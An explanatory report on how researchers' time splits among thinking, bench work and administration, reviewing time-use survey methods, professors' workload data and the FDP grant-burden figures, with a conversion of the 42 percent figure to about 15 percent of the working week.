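# How scientists and engineers divide their time among thinking, bench work and administration

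## What researchers' time surveys count and how they measure it

Time-use research, a branch of social science, records how people divide their hours among activities. Governments and universities apply it to scientists mainly for accounting, because a professor's single salary covers teaching, research and committee work and has to be divided among them. AI systems can read papers, write code, analyse data and draft text, so their effect on science depends in part on how much of a researcher's week goes to tasks like these. The same figures can now help estimate that share, and how much of the work AI would do if it could do all the thinking in research.

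This report uses three categories of work, none of which includes teaching. Cognitive work is work that a person can in principle do through a computer, such as reading, experimental design, data analysis, coding and writing. Bench work needs hands or physical presence with samples, instruments, prototypes or field sites. Administration covers proposals, progress reports, approvals, purchasing, personnel matters and compliance with funders' rules. Much administration is also done on a computer, but its purpose is to run the project rather than to produce findings, and some of it needs the signature of someone legally responsible for it.

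The definitions look clean until someone applies them to a week. Take an imaginary cell biologist, two years past her doctorate, who works 48 hours:

| Activity | Hours | Possible category |
|---|---|---|
| Culturing cells, pipetting, loading samples | 14 | Bench |
| Analysing images, drafting a paper | 14 | Cognitive |
| Ordering supplies, safety forms, expenses | 6 | Administration |
| Sitting beside a PhD student at the microscope | 4 | Bench or cognitive |
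| Writing a grant proposal | 7 | Cognitive or administration |
| Reading papers while a machine runs | 3 | Cognitive or bench |

On the strictest reading, cognitive work takes 14 of the biologist's 48 hours, a time-use share of 29 percent. If every doubtful hour counts as cognitive, the share is 58 percent. The difference comes from how her hours are classified, since she remembers her week perfectly. Her time at the microscope is doubtful because the student does the manual work and she supplies judgement, though she has to be in the room to see what is going wrong. Her grant proposal is also hard to classify, because the research plan may be the hardest thinking she does all year, while the budget tables are paperwork.

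Most published surveys do not divide researchers' time into thinking, bench work and administration. The Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), a US body of federal agencies and research institutions, surveys project leaders about their workload and groups reading, design, experiments, analysis, writing and presenting together as "active research". University surveys usually separate research from teaching and committee service. Estimating the split between thinking and bench work therefore requires finer categories or other kinds of evidence.

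### Who does the research

A principal investigator (PI) leads a funded project and answers for it to the funder. In universities, the PI is usually a professor. Postdoctoral researchers hold a doctorate and work in a PI's group, typically on a fixed-term contract. PhD students do research as part of their training. Technicians run instruments, prepare samples and keep the laboratory working. In industry, engineers and scientists design, build and test products and processes, often without teaching or writing grants.

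Time surveys cover some groups of scientists and engineers much more than others. Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023), in *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, cite a US government survey from 2021 in which 42 percent of scientists and engineers with doctorates worked at educational institutions, 37 percent at for-profit businesses and 15 percent at non-profit organisations or government agencies. Yet professors dominate the time-use literature, partly because they are easy to find. Myers and colleagues built their own sample from university web pages and kept people with the word "professor" in their title. Support staff may also be left out, because the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook that national statistics offices follow when they count research and development (R&D), calls for time surveys of universities to cover employed researchers at a minimum, and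 only "possibly" technicians and other supporting staff.

### Hours, elapsed time and cost

A statement such as "half of research is thinking" can refer to a share of working hours, of elapsed time (from the start of a task to its end, including waiting), or of cost. The OECD's accounts divide cost into labour, other current costs such as supplies and travel, and capital spending on equipment, land and buildings.

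Suppose the biologist tests how a drug affects a cell line. She spends ten hours planning the experiment and analysing the images, two hours on an amended safety approval and eight hours at the bench. The approval takes ten days to arrive and the cells take fourteen days to grow. Adding a day of planning at the start and a day of analysis at the end, she gets the result after 26 days. Thinking makes up half of her 20 hours but takes up only about two of the 26 days, or 8 percent. If her time costs $60 an hour, and reagents and microscope fees come to $2,800, thinking accounts for $600 of the $4,000 total cost, or 15 percent.

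All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process cannot shorten the whole below the time the remaining parts take, applies here to the 26 days and not to the 20 hours. Time surveys measure hours, and readers often mistake their percentages for measures of speed or money.

### Asking people to remember

The cheapest instrument is the stylised question, which asks respondents to estimate their usual hours or percentages from memory. The German Centre for Higher Education Research and Science Studies (DZHW) put one to full-time university staff in Germany between November 2019 and February 2020. DZHW's *Question fb10* asks for the average "proportion of your annual working time" spent on each of several activities. To answer well, respondents have to recall a year of lecture terms, conferences, grant deadlines and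 a quiet August, average their time across it, and divide by total working hours that they have probably never counted.

The strongest evidence on errors in such answers comes from studies of the general workforce, not of scientists. In *The overestimated workweek revisited*, Robinson, Martin and colleagues (2011) compared survey estimates with time diaries in American and Belgian data and found that people overestimated their working hours by 5 to 10 percent. Most of the overestimate came from people who reported long weeks. People who say that professors exaggerate their hours usually have this finding in mind.

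Two economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics disputed it. Frazis and Stewart (2014), in *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, went back to the same American sources. Interviewers for the American Time Use Survey have people account for the previous day, activity by activity, until the times add up to 24 hours. The respondents come from households that have recently finished their months in the Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's labour force survey, so the same people have also estimated their weekly hours from memory. For 2003 to 2007 the comparison came out as follows, in hours per week:

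| Question | Recalled | Diary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual hours, asked at the diary interview | 41.2 | 37.5 | +3.7 |
| Usual hours, asked in the CPS | 40.4 | 38.4 | +2.0 |
| Hours actually worked last week, CPS | 39.7 | 39.5 | +0.2 |
| The same, with diaries only from the CPS's own reference weeks | 39.7 | 40.7 | −0.9 |

People overstate the hours they work in a "usual" week but report last week's hours almost correctly. The wording of the questions probably helps, since Current Population Survey (CPS) interviewers first ask whether the person took any time off last week, then about extra hours, and only then for a total. "Usual" is also ambiguous, because someone can truthfully say that she usually works 40 hours and still average fewer once holidays and sick days are counted.

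Frazis and Stewart found an inconsistency in the earlier article's main table. An average for all workers has to lie between the averages for men and for women, but in one cell it did not, which would require men to make up minus 14 percent of the sample. Frazis and Stewart reworked the data, following the published description in most respects, and got the gaps in the table above. The gap for last week's hours fell from 2.8 in the earlier article to 0.2, and the gap for usual hours in the CPS fell from 3.6 to 2.0. The gap for usual hours asked at the diary interview rose from 3.2 to 3.7.

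They also explained why the link between long reported weeks and large overestimates means less than it seems to. Write a person's reported hours as r = h + e, where h is true hours and e is the reporting error. Then

Cov(r, e) = Cov(h, e) + Var(e).

If people's reporting errors vary at all, reported hours and errors will rise together, even if people who truly work long weeks report them as accurately as anyone else. This is because someone who accidentally adds ten hours can end up among the long-hours respondents as a result. The pattern is therefore no reason to discount a professor's 60-hour week more heavily than a clerk's 38-hour one. *Measuring time at work* (Jacobs, 1998) offers some further reassurance, with a separate measure of work time that correlates well with self-reported weeks, although a correlation cannot detect an overstatement that everybody shares.

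For researchers, the breakdown of hours matters more than the total, and the evidence on its accuracy is more worrying. *Measuring the complexity of hours at work* (2002) reports overestimates of 10 to 15 percent for paid work, up to 50 percent for housework, even when the questions named specific chores such as cooking or laundry, and far more for volunteer work. Like housework, email, ordering, form-filling and short meetings are scattered between other activities. Scientists plausibly overstate these tasks more than they overstate a morning at the microscope, though this is only a guess. If so, recall surveys will tend to exaggerate the time spent on administration.

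### Diaries and random moments

A time diary records activities as they happen or at the end of each day. John Ziker, an anthropologist at Boise State University, adapted a method from fieldwork in which interviewers asked professors to report everything they had done from 4 a.m. the previous day to 4 a.m. on the day of the interview (In Trust, *What do professors do all day?*, 2014). The professors worked an average of 61 hours a week. The *Time Use Study Call for Participants* (2012) describes a web diary for US faculty, modelled on the American Time Use Survey, which its organisers piloted at large Midwestern research universities before extending it.

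Diaries spare respondents from estimating a usual week, and the 24-hour total limits how much they can exaggerate. But one day is a poor guide to how a person usually spends time. A chemist may do no research on a Tuesday in term, so diary studies need many people or many days, spread over the year, to produce stable averages. Diaries are also tedious to keep, and the busiest people have the most reason to decline. Each stretch of time gets only a label, so "Lab, 9 to 12" may include an hour of pipetting and two hours of looking at a plot.

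In random-moment sampling, a phone buzzes at random times and the person notes what she is doing at that instant, instead of recording a whole day. The share of signals at which she reports an activity estimates its share of her time. The method relies little on memory but introduces sampling error. For a true share p and n independent signals, the standard error is about √(p(1 − p)/n). With a true share of 30 percent, 100 signals leave a margin of roughly nine percentage points either way at the usual 95 percent level, and 400 signals leave about four and a half. Signals to the same person are not fully independent, so the real margins are wider. The method also tends to undercount bench work, because someone in gloves, in a clean room or in the middle of a timed reaction is likely to ignore the phone.

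### Watching and logging

In direct observation, an observer records what a scientist does in a notebook or on a coding sheet. This method gives the best account of physical work and how long procedures take, and it captures interruptions that people forget within minutes. It is expensive, so samples are small. People also behave differently when observed, presumably by trying to look busy. A more basic limit for measuring thinking time is that observers cannot tell whether a scientist is working out a proof or thinking about something unrelated to work, and they miss thinking done elsewhere, such as on the walk home.

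Researchers can use software logs to study when scientists work without needing their cooperation. In *Exploring Scientists' Working Timetable*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2013) collected about 1.87 million records of downloads from the scientific publisher Springer over eight days in April 2012 and converted each one to local time. American downloads rose from about 8 a.m. to a peak around 4 p.m. with no dip for lunch, and in Britain the weekend curve was close to the weekday one. The researchers concluded that scientists often work overtime.

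A download log shows that someone at a particular address requested a paper at a particular minute. That person may be a student, and the log doesn't show whether they read the paper or what they did for the rest of the afternoon. In Tianjin, China, overnight downloads on one date ran at ten times the daytime rate, and the researchers replaced this and similar bursts with normal data. Logs also record only what passes through the software. They capture a programmer's day in fine detail but almost nothing of a field geologist's, so estimates based on them are biased toward screen work.

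### University returns

The last instrument is the return that universities require from their own staff. In Britain, these returns are part of the Transparent Approach to Costing (TRAC), a system from around 2000 that shows what teaching, research and other activities cost. Universities can choose among several methods. According to DMU's *Time Allocation Schedule survey (TAS)*, De Montfort University in Leicester collects four quarterly returns from each member of staff, surveying its faculties in turn over three years. American universities have long used effort reports for a narrower purpose, with staff certifying what share of their work went to each federal grant.

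KPMG's *Review of time allocation methods* (2012) found that the British rules let staff look back over as much as six months when reporting their time, and suggested that the guidance might shorten this period. KPMG also wrote that no design can guarantee accurate data, because people may report what they think a manager wants to see. American effort reports encourage the same habit, because certifying a percentage that differs from the budget may lead to a correction to the accounts.

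Academics have little faith in the results. Times Higher Education quoted a letter-writer who called the exercise "garbage" in 2009, arguing that academic work does not fall into discrete categories or typical weeks. KPMG's 2021 *Review of TRAC* reported that most academics saw it as purely a burden and doubted the accuracy of the data they supplied. KPMG also runs the TRAC support unit, so it had no evident motive to overstate these complaints.

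The defence of the returns is that they only have to be right on average. Wonkhe's *A beginners guide to academic workload modelling* argues that if any skew in reporting is universal, the data remain safe as a proportional indicator across a wide population. That is reasonable for comparing physics with history, or one university with another. But if every professor in the country adds five percentage points to research, the national research share will be five points too high. This error matters to anyone asking what fraction of research AI could take over, because the answer depends on the actual share of time spent on each activity.

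### Who answers, and what the form allows

KPMG found response rates above 75 percent for compulsory returns, but voluntary surveys get far fewer responses. Myers and colleagues invited 130,785 professors to complete a questionnaire, and 4,357 (3.3 percent) did. The respondents resembled the rest in publications, citations and grants, although medical school staff were underrepresented, and most of those whose salaries were public had reported them about right. These checks are useful, but they don't show whether the busiest professors were less likely to respond, which is the bias that would matter most in a study of time. So the choice is often between a voluntary survey that most people ignore and a compulsory return that most people complete, but with their employer in mind.

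Some surveys collect the hours people expect to work. Myers and colleagues, guided by pilot studies, had professors state the hours they expect to work over the coming five years, to smooth out unusual weeks. Such estimates are steadier than recollections of last week but more prone to optimism, since few people allow for committee work they have not yet taken on. *Workload planning*, which some British universities use for their TRAC data, also relies on intended hours.

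*Faculty Time Allocation at Historically Black Universities* (2021) asked professors what percentage of their time they currently gave to each activity, what they would ideally give, and what they believed their institution expected. Of the 473 professors invited, 84 answered, and their current and ideal shares for research and teaching differed in every group. *Faculty Workload in a Research Intensive University* instead asked professors at one Canadian university about a typical heavy month and a typical light one, which at least keeps them from describing a single month as if it were the whole year.

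Most of these forms require the percentages to add up to 100, so an error in one category changes the others. A professor who spends 20 hours a week on teaching, 20 on research and 10 on administration has shares of 40, 40 and 20 percent. If she remembers the first two correctly but puts administration at 15 hours, her research share falls to 36 percent. Percentages also don't show the length of the week, since 40 percent is 16 hours of a 40-hour week but 24 hours of a 60-hour week.

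The categories a survey offers affect its results as much as the arithmetic does. In the Canadian study, administration took 5.8 percent of a 57-hour week, while Ziker, in *The Long, Lonely Job of Homo Academicus*, put administrative tasks unrelated to teaching and research at 30 percent. The universities and methods differ, but the Canadian form also had a separate heading for service, which took another 14.8 percent, and a committee meeting could go under either heading.

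### How the answers enter national statistics

In many countries, the government's annual figures for university R&D spending are based on time surveys. The surveys are needed because a ministry pays each university a block grant, a single sum for teaching, research, administration and buildings, and the university itself often does not know how much of it goes to research. The OECD calls the research part "general university funds" and notes that it accounts for most university R&D spending in many countries.

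Statisticians estimate a university's R&D with an R&D coefficient, the fraction of staff time that goes to research. Suppose a faculty has 200 researchers and labour costs of $30 million. If the researchers report in a survey that they spend 40 percent of their time on research, the statisticians record $12 million of R&D and 80 full-time equivalents, meaning as much work as 80 people doing nothing but research. They can apply the same fraction to overheads such as heating and general administration, but they mostly classify machinery by each item's intended use. If the researchers overstate their research time by five percentage points, the accounts overstate R&D by 10 full-time equivalents and $1.5 million in labour costs.

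The OECD therefore offers optional rules for the surveys. Researchers should fill in the form themselves, rather than the university's administration. The answers should cover the whole year, for instance through one typical week in the lecture period and one outside it. Surveys should be at most five years apart. Respondents first state their contractual hours and then give their time use in percentages.

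The rules also cover some borderline cases. Supervising a doctoral student counts as R&D when it amounts to directing a project with a real element of novelty, and as teaching when it consists of instruction in methods or correcting a thesis. Reading counts as R&D only if the researcher does it for a specific project. Presenting one's own results at a conference may count, but attending generally does not. Keeping up with the field mostly falls outside R&D, though many scientists would call it the core of their thinking time.

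The OECD's scheme divides researchers' time into R&D, teaching and other work, and counts the administration of R&D as R&D. The hours a professor spends on a progress report to a funder are therefore included in the official total as research. Someone who takes a research share from national statistics and adds an administration share from a different survey will count those hours twice.

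## How professors' working weeks divide

The broadest recent figures for American professors come from Myers and colleagues, who surveyed professors at the 158 institutions with the largest research budgets, sending invitations between October 2022 and March 2023. The 4,357 respondents come from every field, with 28 percent in medicine and health and 19 percent in the humanities and related subjects.

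Respondents first estimated how many hours a week they would work on average over the next five years, choosing from five-hour bands. They then divided that time by percentage among six categories: research, including supervising others; fundraising for research; teaching or advising outside their own research; administration or committee service; clinical practice; and everything else, such as consulting. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) gives the results in hours for 4,003 of these professors. Most of those left out had no salary from their main institution.

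| Activity | Average share of week | Mean hours | Median hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 37% | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Fundraising | 9% | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Administration | 16% | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Teaching, clinical and other work | 38% | 18.1 | 17.2 |
| Whole week | 100% | 48.6 | 48.0 |

Teaching makes up 27 of the 38 percentage points in the fourth row. The shares come from the full sample, whose average week is slightly longer, at 49.1 hours.

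Professors' working weeks vary widely around the average. The standard deviation of research time is 9.6 hours, so professors one standard deviation below the mean do about 9 hours of research a week, and those one above do about 28. Fundraising time is even more uneven. In *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2024), more than a third of the 4,135 respondents who expected to do both research and other duties expected to do no fundraising. The remaining 2,640 expected to spend an average of 7 hours a week on it, alongside 19.5 hours of research, 12.5 of teaching and 11.8 of administration, clinical work and other tasks.

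Myers tested whether those 7 hours of fundraising come out of research by comparing professors with similar grant funding who planned to spend different amounts of time raising it. He used a statistical procedure to pick control variables from a long list. As a second check, he used the grant money that other professors in the same field expected to raise per hour of effort, a rough measure of how hard money is to win there. Professors who planned more fundraising did not plan detectably less research, while teaching and administration displaced research at a significantly higher rate. Myers's explanation is that writing a proposal improves the project, which makes more research worthwhile. However, a professor with a promising idea might do more of both, whatever the proposal contributes. Myers concedes that he has no decisive answer to this objection, and that the time allocations are unverified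 forecasts.

### After tenure

Myers and colleagues also compared professors by how far they were from their tenure decision, the review that determines whether a professor gets a permanent post, from six years before it to fifteen years after. Professors past the decision expected to do much more administration than those before it, slightly more teaching and other work, and less research and fundraising. Over the first ten years after tenure, the increase in administration, teaching and other work accounts for about 80 percent of the decline in research and fundraising time.

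The 80 percent figure is an accounting result. If a professor's research and fundraising fall by five hours a week after tenure while her teaching, administration and other work rise by four, the added work accounts for 80 percent of the decline, and she works one hour less overall. The calculation doesn't show whether she was pushed into the committee work or took it on because she was tired of the laboratory.

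If most of the research time that professors lose after tenure goes into other duties, they may be just as productive per hour of research as before. Studies that track only publications find that output drops after the tenure decision, and readers tend to infer that professors with permanent posts slack off. But publications per year are an imperfect guide to publications per research hour. The correlation between the two was 0.69 among the respondents whom Myers and colleagues could match to publication records.

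The evidence for the career pattern is limited because Myers and colleagues surveyed professors only once, comparing younger ones with older ones rather than following the same people over time. The group past the tenure decision includes only those who got tenure, and they belong to an earlier generation, which may always have had different habits.

The second problem comes from the five-year question. Professors awaiting a tenure decision expected it in 2.6 years on average, so roughly half of their forecast period falls after it. If they foresaw the extra committee work, their answers already include some of it, and the real jump at tenure is larger than the survey suggests.

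The heaviest administrative loads come later, with jobs such as department chair. At Iowa State University in spring 2023, department chairs spent 29.7 hours of a 52-hour week on administration and service and 7.2 hours on research (Krapfl 2023, *Survey*). Tenured and tenure-track professors there spent 7.4 hours on administration and service and 21.4 hours on research.

### What professors would pay to avoid administration

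Bertolotti and colleagues used the same survey to put a price on administrative time. Respondents considered four hypothetical offers from their university, each lasting five years. Two provided more research money, $250,000 or $1 million, for a lower salary. A third removed all administrative duties, also for a lower salary. The fourth added 20 hours of such duties a month for a higher salary. For each offer, respondents gave the lowest salary at which they would accept it.

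The researchers averaged the answers to the two questions about duties and converted them to an hourly rate. For instance, someone who wants an extra $16,320 a year to take on 20 more hours a month values each hour at $68. The median was also $68, so the typical professor would give up that much salary to shed one hour of administration. A professor with the sample's median salary of $140,000 and its median 48-hour week earns about $56 an hour over 52 weeks, so professors value an hour free of administration at somewhat more than their average hourly pay.

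No money changed hands, and Bertolotti and colleagues checked for signs of careless answers. As expected, professors with higher hourly pay named higher prices for their time. The researchers also asked what respondents would pay for fast internet at home, which should have nothing to do with their views on committees. The two sets of answers were correlated, so some people probably name high prices for everything, but the correlation was weak. People often demand more to take on a burden than they would pay to escape one. If professors did so here, averaging the answers to those two kinds of question gives a figure above what they would actually pay. The $68 figure also doesn't measure the value of research time, because a professor relieved of an hour's committee work might spend that hour at home.

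To estimate what an hour of research is worth, the same paper models each professor's output as

Y = αB^γR^(1−γ),

where B is research funding, R is research time, α is the professor's productivity and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of money relative to time. Bertolotti and colleagues estimated γ from the salary trade-offs. It is highest in chemistry and engineering, lowest in the social sciences, and between 0.2 and 0.6 for about four-fifths of respondents. At γ = 0.2, doubling a professor's research hours on the same budget raises output by 74 percent. At γ = 0.6 it raises output by only 32 percent. These estimates reflect what professors believe about their own work, and the researchers assumed the form of the equation. Still, they are a reason not to read a 37 percent share of time as a 37 percent share of what produces results.

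### Why other surveys give different shares

*2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) reports on the second Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP) survey. The 13,453 respondents, 26 percent of those invited, were principal investigators with active federal projects in the 2010–11 academic year. On average, they spent 49.8 percent of their working time on research, 20.1 percent on instruction, 9.7 percent on service directly related to research, and 20.4 percent on other service, including administration and clinical work.

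Universities in Iowa collect similar figures for the state Board of Regents. Iowa State asked professors to track their hours in different weeks of the fall 2018 semester, and 82 percent responded, according to Inside Iowa State's *Report shows how a faculty work week is spent*. The Iowa Board of Regents (2009) also published a breakdown for the University of Northern Iowa.

| Who answered | Research | Teaching | Everything else |
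|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded PIs, 2012 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Professors at large research universities, 2022–23 | 37%, or 46% with fundraising | 27% | 27% |
| Iowa State, tenured and tenure-track, 2018 | 39% | 40% | 20% |
| University of Northern Iowa, all faculty, 2008 | 18% | 62% | 20% |

The first two rows differ mostly because the surveys defined research differently and sampled different people. The FDP's research category includes time spent on proposals, reports and other requirements, which took 42 percent of PIs' time on federal projects. Myers and colleagues listed fundraising separately, and adding it to research raises their research share from 37 to 46 percent. The FDP also surveyed only people who had won federal money, and just 1 percent of them worked in the humanities, arts or architecture. The closest match in the later survey is the group of 2,640 professors who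 expected to raise funds. They spent 26.5 hours of a week of about 51 on research and fundraising, or 52 percent, close to the FDP's 50 percent. However, they taught more and did less service than the FDP's PIs.

The research share at Iowa State is also low because the university counts mentoring student research as instruction, while Myers and colleagues told respondents to count supervision as research. Tenured and tenure-track professors there reported 8.8 hours a week of instruction beyond ordinary teaching, a category that includes this mentoring along with advising and course development. If half of those hours went to supervising research, counting them as research would raise the research share from 39 to 47 percent.

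The time of year also matters, because Iowa State collected its data during the semester, while a five-year average includes summers. A professor who follows the Iowa State pattern for 40 weeks, spends eight summer weeks entirely on research and works equally long weeks throughout would spend 40 percent of her time on research in term and 50 percent over the year. The season may also help explain why Iowa State's professors logged a 54.8-hour week while the national sample expected to work 49, although people usually overestimate their hours when they rely on memory. Professors may also report longer weeks because they know who will see the results. According to the University of Northern Iowa's *Faculty Activity Reporting, Spring 2025* (2025), the study will help inform outsiders about "the many valuable activities being performed by our faculty", which gives professors little encouragement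 to report a light week.

The University of Northern Iowa's 18 percent mostly reflects a different kind of university, though the figure also covers all faculty. Job type makes a similar difference within a single campus. At Iowa State in 2018, term faculty, who are not on the tenure track, spent 75 percent of their time on instruction and 12 percent on research. National averages therefore depend heavily on how many teaching-focused staff a survey includes.

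Professors at the Canadian research university discussed earlier spent about 21 percent of their week on administration and service, similar to the roughly 17 percent that Iowa State professors spent on administration, service and outreach.

Changes over time are harder to interpret than differences between universities. In the FDP surveys, the research share fell from 58.1 percent in 2005 to 49.8 percent in 2012, while service unrelated to research rose from 13.7 to 20.4 percent. Schneider and colleagues warn that changes in the wording of the question may explain some of the difference. The 2012 survey also included PIs without faculty status, whom the 2005 survey had excluded. At Iowa State, the research share of tenured and tenure-track professors was almost the same in 2018 and 2023, at 39 and 40 percent.

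### What counts as research

The research categories in the other surveys, like the FDP's "active research", do not separate thinking from bench work. Myers and colleagues count reading, dissecting a mouse and discussing a student's results all as research. Iowa State's "scholarship, research and creative work" also covers the work of painters and composers.

Professors in the same field can spend their research time very differently. Of two biologists who each report 18.5 hours of research, one could spend them at a microscope and the other in an office reading drafts, having done no bench work for ten years.

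## Time spent on grants and compliance

Requirements time is the time a principal investigator (PI) spends on administration for a funded project, from the proposal to the final report. The Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP) has surveyed American PIs about it three times, and people who want less bureaucracy in science often quote the headline result, 42 percent. Requirements time takes up closer to 15 percent of the working week, though many readers take the 42 percent to be that share.

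### The three surveys

In the first FDP survey, run in the fall of 2005, full-time faculty members who led or co-led active federal grants estimated that, on average, administration took 42 percent of their time on federal projects and research took the rest. *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* (Rockwell, 2009) reports that 73 of the FDP's 99 member institutions took part. They identified 23,325 eligible faculty members, of whom 6,081 (26 percent) sent valid replies.

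For the 2012 survey, the Federal Demonstration Partnership invited 53,428 principal investigators at 111 institutions, and 13,453 took part. Schneider and colleagues asked them to divide their time on federally funded research among five activities.

| Activity | What it includes | Share of time on federal research |
|---|---|---|
| Active research | Reading, designing studies, experiments, analysis, writing up, presenting | 57.7% |
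| Proposal preparation | Writing and submitting proposals, preparing budgets | 15.4% |
| Post-award administration | Purchasing, supervising budgets, managing staff, complying with regulations | 13.6% |
| Report preparation | Required progress and final reports | 7.6% |
| Pre-award administration | Applying for approvals, developing protocols, drafting security plans | 5.7% |

The last four rows add up to 42.3 percent. A chart in the same report gives 6.7 percent for both report preparation and pre-award administration, which is probably a mistake. *Results of the 2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, 2013) gives totals of 21.1 percent for work before an award and 21.2 percent for work after it. The table's figures match these totals, but using 6.7 for both activities would change them to 22.1 and 20.3 percent.

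The third survey, in 2018, drew 11,167 replies, according to the Good Science Project's *Reducing Bureaucracy*, and the share of time spent on requirements rose to 44.3 percent. Masucci (2025), in *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP*, describes the two-point rise as statistically significant. But with more than 24,000 replies across the two surveys, a small difference in who chose to reply could also produce a statistically significant rise.

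The results for 2005 and 2012 are almost identical, but they may not cover the same work. Rockwell writes that the 2005 figure leaves out new proposals and competitive renewals, because PIs cannot charge that time to an existing grant. The 2012 figure includes proposals. If PIs in 2005 did leave them out, the share of federal research time spent on all other requirements fell from 42 percent to 27 percent in seven years. Yet 68 percent of PIs in 2012 agreed that their administrative workload had grown over the previous five or six years. Many PIs in 2005 probably counted their proposals anyway. The 2005 form had a heading for pre-award activities that included preparing budgets, and PIs would naturally have recorded time spent on grant applications there.

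The Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), which exists to reduce paperwork, ran all three surveys and asked principal investigators (PIs) for percentages from memory. PIs with a grievance had more reason than others to spend up to half an hour on the form. In 2012 the FDP wrote to 5,000 randomly chosen PIs by post as well as by email to see whether the method of invitation affected the answers. The comparison cannot show how PIs who ignored every invitation would have answered.

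### From 42 percent to 15 percent

The FDP's percentages are shares of the time PIs spend on federally funded research. The total behind the 42 percent figure excludes the hours they spend on teaching, committees and research paid for by other funders.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* in September 2025. According to its executive summary, the typical academic researcher spends more than 40 percent of "federally funded research time" on administrative and regulatory matters. The first chapter has only "research time", so the figure can be misread as a share of all of a scientist's time. News coverage was sometimes more careful. Chemistry World's *Survey finds principal investigators’ time taken up by grant writing* kept the limitation to government projects in its first sentence.

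Schneider and colleagues supply the numbers for a conversion. PIs in 2012 spent 49.8 percent of their working time on research, and 72.8 percent of that research was on federally funded projects. Requirements took 42.3 percent of the time on those projects, so as a share of all working time they took

0.498 × 0.728 × 0.423 = 0.153,

or about 15 percent. In a 50-hour week, that is 7.7 hours.

| Activity on federal projects | Share of working week | Hours in a 50-hour week |
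|---|---|---|
| Active research | 21% | 10.5 |
| Proposal preparation | 5.6% | 2.8 |
| Post-award administration | 4.9% | 2.5 |
| Report preparation | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| Pre-award administration | 2.1% | 1.0 |
| All requirements | 15% | 7.7 |

A product of averages equals the average of the products only if the shares are unrelated across PIs. For the research share R and the federal share F,

E(RF) = E(R)E(F) + ρσ<sub>R</sub>σ<sub>F</sub>,

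where ρ is the correlation between them and the σs are their standard deviations, roughly 20 and 26 percentage points in the survey. Suppose that PIs who do more research also depend more on federal money, with a correlation of 0.3. The 15.3 percent then becomes 16.0. Another correlation pulls the other way. PIs who got more than 90 percent of their research funding from federal sources lost about 38 percent of their federal research time to requirements, compared with 46 percent among those who got 70 percent or less. Neither effect looks large enough to move the result by more than a point or two.

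At Virginia Commonwealth University, the 92 PIs who answered the third survey spent an average of 48 percent of their time on research, 75 percent of it federally funded, and lost 44.6 percent of their federal research time to requirements (Leonard, 2020, *Federal Demonstration Partnership*). As a rough check, multiplying these figures gives 16 percent of the working week spent on requirements for federal research.

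The 15 percent of a PI's week spent on federal requirements excludes paperwork for foundations, companies and state governments. If those funders' requirements took as much time per hour of research as federal ones do, the total would be 21 percent. PIs spent another fifth of their week on service unrelated to research, including committee work, clinical duties and running a department.

Masucci's slides for the FDP give a higher figure, "~12 hours a week spent on research requirements", without showing how the FDP got it. If 12 hours is 44.3 percent of federal research time, the average PI spends 27 hours a week on federal research. If PIs spent the same share of their week on federal research as in 2012, they would be working 75 hours a week, far more than any survey of professors has found. If the FDP applied the 44.3 percent to all research time, the 27 hours would be half of a 54-hour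 week, which is believable. The 12 hours may therefore come from the usual misreading of the percentage as a share of all research time, though PIs in 2018 may also have had more federal work than those in 2012.

The hours that PIs reported in 2012 give the higher figure some support, however. PIs whose administrative duties were mostly common ones, such as managing budgets and staff, thought that good assistance would save them a third of their administrative time, and the median saving was about four hours a week. That implies 12 hours of administration a week. Dividing one median by another is crude, and PIs who recall scattered chores may well overstate them more in hours than in percentages. The evidence suggests a range of 8 to 12 hours a week, and the calculation behind the lower figure is more reliable.

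Proposals and reports, which are mostly writing rather than form-filling, make up 23 of the 42.3 percentage points. The other 19.3 points, for approvals, purchasing, staff and compliance, come to about 7 percent of the working week, or three and a half hours.

Rockwell estimated the cost of this administrative work by valuing the time that the 2005 respondents spent on federal projects at typical faculty salaries. She correctly applied the 42 percent to that total and got $97 million, or about $16,000 per respondent. Federal grants do not pay for time spent on new proposals, so if PIs included any of that time in the 42 percent, universities rather than federal agencies bore that part of the cost.

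### Animals, people and budgets

Schneider and colleagues listed 23 administrative duties and asked PIs which applied to their federal projects. The average PI had between eight and nine. At least 80 percent had to manage project finances, deal with personnel and complete effort reports. PIs then rated how much time each of their duties took away from active research, from 1 for "not at all" to 5 for "very much".

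PIs gave the worst ratings to rules on research subjects. About a quarter of PIs worked with animals, and almost 80 percent of them said that complying with animal care rules took at least some time from research. Of the 44 percent who studied people, about 70 percent said the same of ethics review. The figure was about two-thirds for finances and for personnel, and less than a fifth for conflict-of-interest forms. Managing staff, which few people would call paperwork, scored 3.55, close to the 3.62 for writing a first application to an animal care committee. Waiting for an ethics board's comments scored 3.00, although waiting delays a project more than it takes up anyone's time.

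Rockwell found a similar order in 2005. Progress reports were the heaviest duty on average, followed by hiring, but approvals ranked first for PIs who worked with people or animals. Duties that matter in only one field are also hard to see in the averages. Patent and copyright applications, for example, scored 1.46 overall but 3.58 among engineers.

These ratings identify the duties that PIs notice most but do not measure hours. The time shares suggest that special approvals add less time than the complaints imply. Schneider and colleagues grouped PIs by the combination of duties they faced.

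| Duties | Share of PIs | Requirements as a share of federal research time |
|---|---|---|
| Few administrative duties | 6% | 31% |
| Mostly finances, personnel and effort reports | 27% | 40% |
| The same, plus one area such as human or animal subjects | 42% | 43% |
| The same, plus two or more areas or national security rules | 25% | 46% |

PIs with one special area reported spending only about three percentage points more of their time on requirements than those with the common duties alone. Even PIs with few administrative duties lost 31 percent of their federal research time to requirements, and proposals and reports accounted for 20 of those 31 points. Going by these figures, most of the time spent on requirements would remain even if ethics and animal review were abolished. The groups also differ in other ways, such as the size of their grants, so the gaps between them are only a rough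 guide to how much time each duty takes.

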